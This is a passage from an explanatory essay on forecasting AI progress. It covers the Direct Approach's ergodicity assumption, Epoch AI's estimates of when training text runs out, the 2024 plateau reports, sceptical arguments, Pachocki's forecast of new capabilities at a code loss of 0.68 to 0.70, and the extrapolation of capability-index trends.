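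The method also assumes that language is ergodic: roughly, that any sufficiently long text is representative of the whole source, so the evidence per token settles at a stable average. The review doubts that this holds for texts containing new discoveries, and the objection is serious. Suppose the model gives the decisive idea in a 5,600-token paper a probability about 1,000 times too low but predicts everything else perfectly. The idea then adds only 0.0012 nats per token to the loss. An ideal judge could reach odds of 1,000 to 1 from it, but a judge 53 times slower would reach only about 1.1 to 1. The model could therefore pass the test by writing competent papers with nothing new in them. A real expert would pay more attention to the main idea than to ordinary wording, so a single slowdown factor is the wrong way to describe the expert.

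The Direct Approach compares a model with the text that people write, which can reflect weeks of thought, rather than with their guesses about the next word. People predict the next word worse than even early language models, but this does not undermine the use of a model's loss to judge whether it reasons as well as a person. However, Hoffmann's constants come from web text, and the reducible loss on scientific papers may fall at a different rate.

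Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to replace the poll. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers could compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. They also suggested testing the method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed to match people is already known.

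### When the text runs out

Other forecasters have tried to predict when scaling would stop. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

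The revised date was later partly because the new forecast used a broader definition of useful text. The 2022 estimate had separated high-quality sources, such as books and papers, from the rest of the web. Experiments had since shown that carefully filtered web pages work well as training data and that developers can repeat text several times with little loss in performance.

The date also depends on how developers use their compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. At 100 tokens per parameter, it needs about 41 trillion, or 14%. Training once on all 300 trillion tokens at the lower ratio would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 270 times as much compute. The stock could therefore last well beyond 2026 if developers keep improving their models mainly by means other than training on more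 data.

Finnveden had been less worried about the limit. In 2020 he estimated that the largest public text collection held a little over one trillion tokens, and he thought developers could train on at least ten times as much by adding more web pages, books and other sources. That guess was right, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens four years later.

Developers rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. Still, pretraining clearly kept improving despite the 2022 forecast, since loss at OpenAI fell unusually fast in 2026. A shortage of the best text may have led developers to filter and repeat text and to use synthetic data, all of which can keep lowering loss without more new human writing.

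### The plateau reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people concluded that the scaling laws had broken down.

The loss of OpenAI's models stopped improving for a long time after GPT-4, which partly supports the reports. The exception was Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the much later GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5. Loss did eventually start improving again, which the blog dates to GPT-5.3.

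The reports were broadly right about OpenAI's slow progress, but wrong as a forecast if they meant that pretraining had reached its limit. Slow progress doesn't show that the scaling law failed, because a company that scales up badly, or not at all, can have a flat loss curve even if the law still holds. Testing the law would require knowing the compute and data behind GPT-4.5 and comparing its loss with the loss OpenAI had predicted.

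Raschka says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", because reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention. He takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation. The chart does show that pretraining could still improve, but most of OpenAI's improvement came after he made the argument. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible. If Ord is right, the standstill and the acceleration in the curve could both be smaller than they look.

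### The sceptical case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI scaling myths*, argued more broadly against extrapolation. They pointed out that scaling laws predict only perplexity, whereas users care about new abilities, and no comparable law predicts when those will appear or whether they will keep appearing. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text. They also thought developers were already close to running out of high-quality data and under strong pressure to make models smaller. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence.

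Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between perplexity and abilities has held up best, since reinforcement learning has greatly raised the capability scores of OpenAI's models with almost no change in loss. But they went too far in calling perplexity more or less irrelevant to users. When a developer keeps its methods fixed, lower loss usually comes with better scores, and forecasts of average scores have been useful for short extrapolations.

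The claim that models can do little beyond their training tasks has fared worst, given the new proofs of 2026. The prediction about scaling *alone* is harder to judge, because developers changed almost everything else while they scaled pretraining. Anyone who read that prediction as a limit on AI progress would have been badly wrong, though it could still be true as written.

### New capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70

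Pachocki has made the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor thought scaling laws could not support. According to overfeed.news, he expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its held-out code. He also thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

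GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 in November 2026. When a released model will reach Pachocki's range depends on which past rate continues.

| Assumed yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.04, the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 |
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 2029 | 2030 |

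OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, would get there in about two and a half to four months at the fastest of these rates.

The compute required is even less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss of its code. As a rough illustration, suppose the exponents from the Chinchilla refit applied to this code and OpenAI's methods stayed the same. Reaching the range would then take 2 to 3 times as much compute as GPT-6.2 Astra if the irreducible loss were 0.3, and about 15 to 50 times as much if it were 0.6.

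Pachocki expects new capabilities mainly because earlier drops in loss came with new abilities, most recently in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. But nobody had fitted a curve from loss to mathematical discovery, and post-training had also contributed. The forecast is hard to test because it does not specify which capabilities would count. Kaplan makes the more limited claim that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

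Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This seems right for the capabilities people care about most. OpenAI kept the losses secret, so outsiders could hardly have predicted capabilities from them, and OpenAI has published no earlier prediction that a loss of 0.76 would bring new mathematics. The objection would be too strong if it also covered benchmark scores, because Finnveden predicted average scores from loss with some success, and Meta predicted Llama 3's score on a science test from its loss on the answers.

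OpenAI could test Pachocki's forecast more fairly by naming specific problems and success rates before a model reaches 0.70. The company said in its 2023 GPT-4 report that it planned to register such predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal.

### Extending the capability trend

Forecasters can also extend the trend in capability scores instead of loss. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index, above the earlier trend. At the same rate of progress, the best score would be about 188 in November 2027.

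On a benchmark with a difficulty of 174 and a made-up steepness of 0.1, a model at 174 on the index scores 50% and one at 188 scores about 80%. As this example shows, the trend can predict performance on tests similar to those in the index, but it does not identify which new tasks models will be able to do.

This trend is plotted against time, not compute or data. Extending it assumes that larger training runs, better text, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning will together keep producing gains at the same pace, even if the contribution of each changes. That assumption failed in 2024, when OpenAI's capability gains roughly doubled in speed as it began training models to reason. A forecaster who had extended OpenAI's earlier trend would have expected only about half the progress that followed.
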